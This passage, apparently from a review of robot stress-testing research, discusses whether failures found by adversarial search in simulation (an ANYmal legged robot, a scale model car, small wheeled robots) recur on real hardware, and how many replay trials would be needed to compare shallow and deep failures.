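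With orientation errors of up to 3°, ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground, and the team stopped the run before the robot fell. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, it stayed up. In simulation, the robot fell at 3° and stayed up at 2°. Shi and colleagues don't state how many times they repeated either test, so we can't calculate a reproduction rate. The robot's own orientation estimate was at times off by almost 3° while it walked on a flat indoor floor, so errors of about this size do occur in practice.

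The two settings amount to a line test on hardware. The boundary lies between 2° and 3° in both simulation and reality, so the two boundaries differ by less than 1° along this line, and reducing the largest error by at most 1° would prevent the failure. But the boundary could be anywhere in that range, so it's unclear how far past it the 3° attack is. A test at 2.5° would have narrowed this down.

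The attacker is harder to compare with an ordinary scenario because it can react to the robot. If the robot's foot lands slightly early, the attacker can adjust its next disturbance. A recorded sequence of disturbances stays the same, so it might fail to topple the robot even when the live attacker succeeds.

Further simulations show that an attacker can reliably cause a failure that is otherwise very rare. Shi and colleagues attacked a simpler walking controller with pushes of up to 100 newtons. Four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the trained attacker made the robot fall every time. In another test, 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and only three succeeded. Random testing would have suggested that the controller was safe.

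Training can also move the boundary a long way. After the team trained the competition controller further against the attacks, new attackers could not topple the robot in simulation or in the real world, even with orientation errors of up to 5°.

### A model car that crashes more often than its simulation

Dawson and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale car to test failures that their sampling method, RADIUM, had found in simulation. The car had to overtake two other vehicles using images from a depth camera. It crashed in the worst scenario, as it had in simulation. After the team repaired the policy and searched again, the car avoided a crash in the worst scenario from the new search. These are demonstrations of single cases, with no count of repeated runs.

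The worst scenario in RADIUM's sample may also lie much deeper than a typical one.

In a second demonstration with small wheeled robots, three seekers tried to detect five hiders. The team optimized the hiders' paths in simulation against a fixed search pattern, and the hiders also evaded the seekers on hardware.

Dawson and colleagues also gave each driving policy 20 hardware trials under random conditions. The original policy failed in 25% of them and the repaired one in 5%. In 1,000 simulated trials, the failure rates were 4.4% and 0.6%. None of these trials replayed a failure found by the search, so they don't measure how often those failures recur on hardware. The hardware difference, 5 failures versus 1, could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but the simulated difference is much too large for that.

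The trials are more useful for measuring how the real car differs from the simulated one. If the original policy's real failure rate were 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 trials would occur only about once in 700 experiments. In the flat-boundary model, a failure rate of 4.4% puts the boundary 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, and a rate of 25% puts it at 0.7. The real boundary would then be about one standard deviation closer to normal conditions, though with so few trials the estimate ranges from 0.5 to 1.6.

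With a shift of one standard deviation and a physical deviation of 0.3, a failure exactly on the simulated boundary would recur almost every time on the real car. The crash in the demonstration therefore doesn't show that the failure had any margin in simulation. Extra random variation on hardware could also raise the failure rate without any shift, but only if it were more than twice as large as the spread of the test conditions.

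### Shallow and deep failures on the same robot

The rover, the car and the arm in Hickok's benchmark all failed more often in reality than in simulation. Replaying simulated successes as well as failures reveals this shift, but only Sohail and colleagues did this systematically with disturbances from their search.

They were also the only team to choose their failures by a stated sampling rule. Most of the other hardware tests used a few selected examples, often without reporting repeats. Goel and colleagues repeated their tests most often, but on only four deformed objects. Even hundreds of attempts on so few different failures would not show how often a typical failure from the search recurs.

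Another limitation is that none of these searches looked for the most likely failure or stopped at the smallest change that caused one, the two approaches most likely to end at the decision boundary. Most instead rewarded lower success, weaker grasps or quicker falls, so their results mainly show that failures from this kind of search can occur on hardware.

None of these studies was designed to compare how often shallow and deep failures recur when replayed on the same robot. Plugs A and B come closest, but they are only two shapes. The lotion bottle and the can of soup also differed in failure depth, but each has only one reported outcome, so they can't show whether one failure recurs more often than the other.

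Such a comparison would need few trials. Suppose a team replays shallow failures, which lie on the simulated boundary, and deep failures, which have a margin of 1.645 times the physical deviation. Without a systematic shift, the reproduction-rate formula predicts that 50% of the shallow failures and 95% of the deep ones will recur. Replaying about 15 different failures of each kind, once each, would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

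The difference is harder to detect if the real robot fails more easily than the simulated one. If hardware shifts every scenario towards failure by one physical deviation, the predicted reproduction rates become 84% for shallow failures and 99.6% for deep ones, and the team would need nearly 50 failures of each kind. It could check for such a shift by also replaying scenarios in which the simulated robot only just succeeded. If most of those fail on the real robot, the shallow failures reproduce so often because of the shift, not because of their margin.
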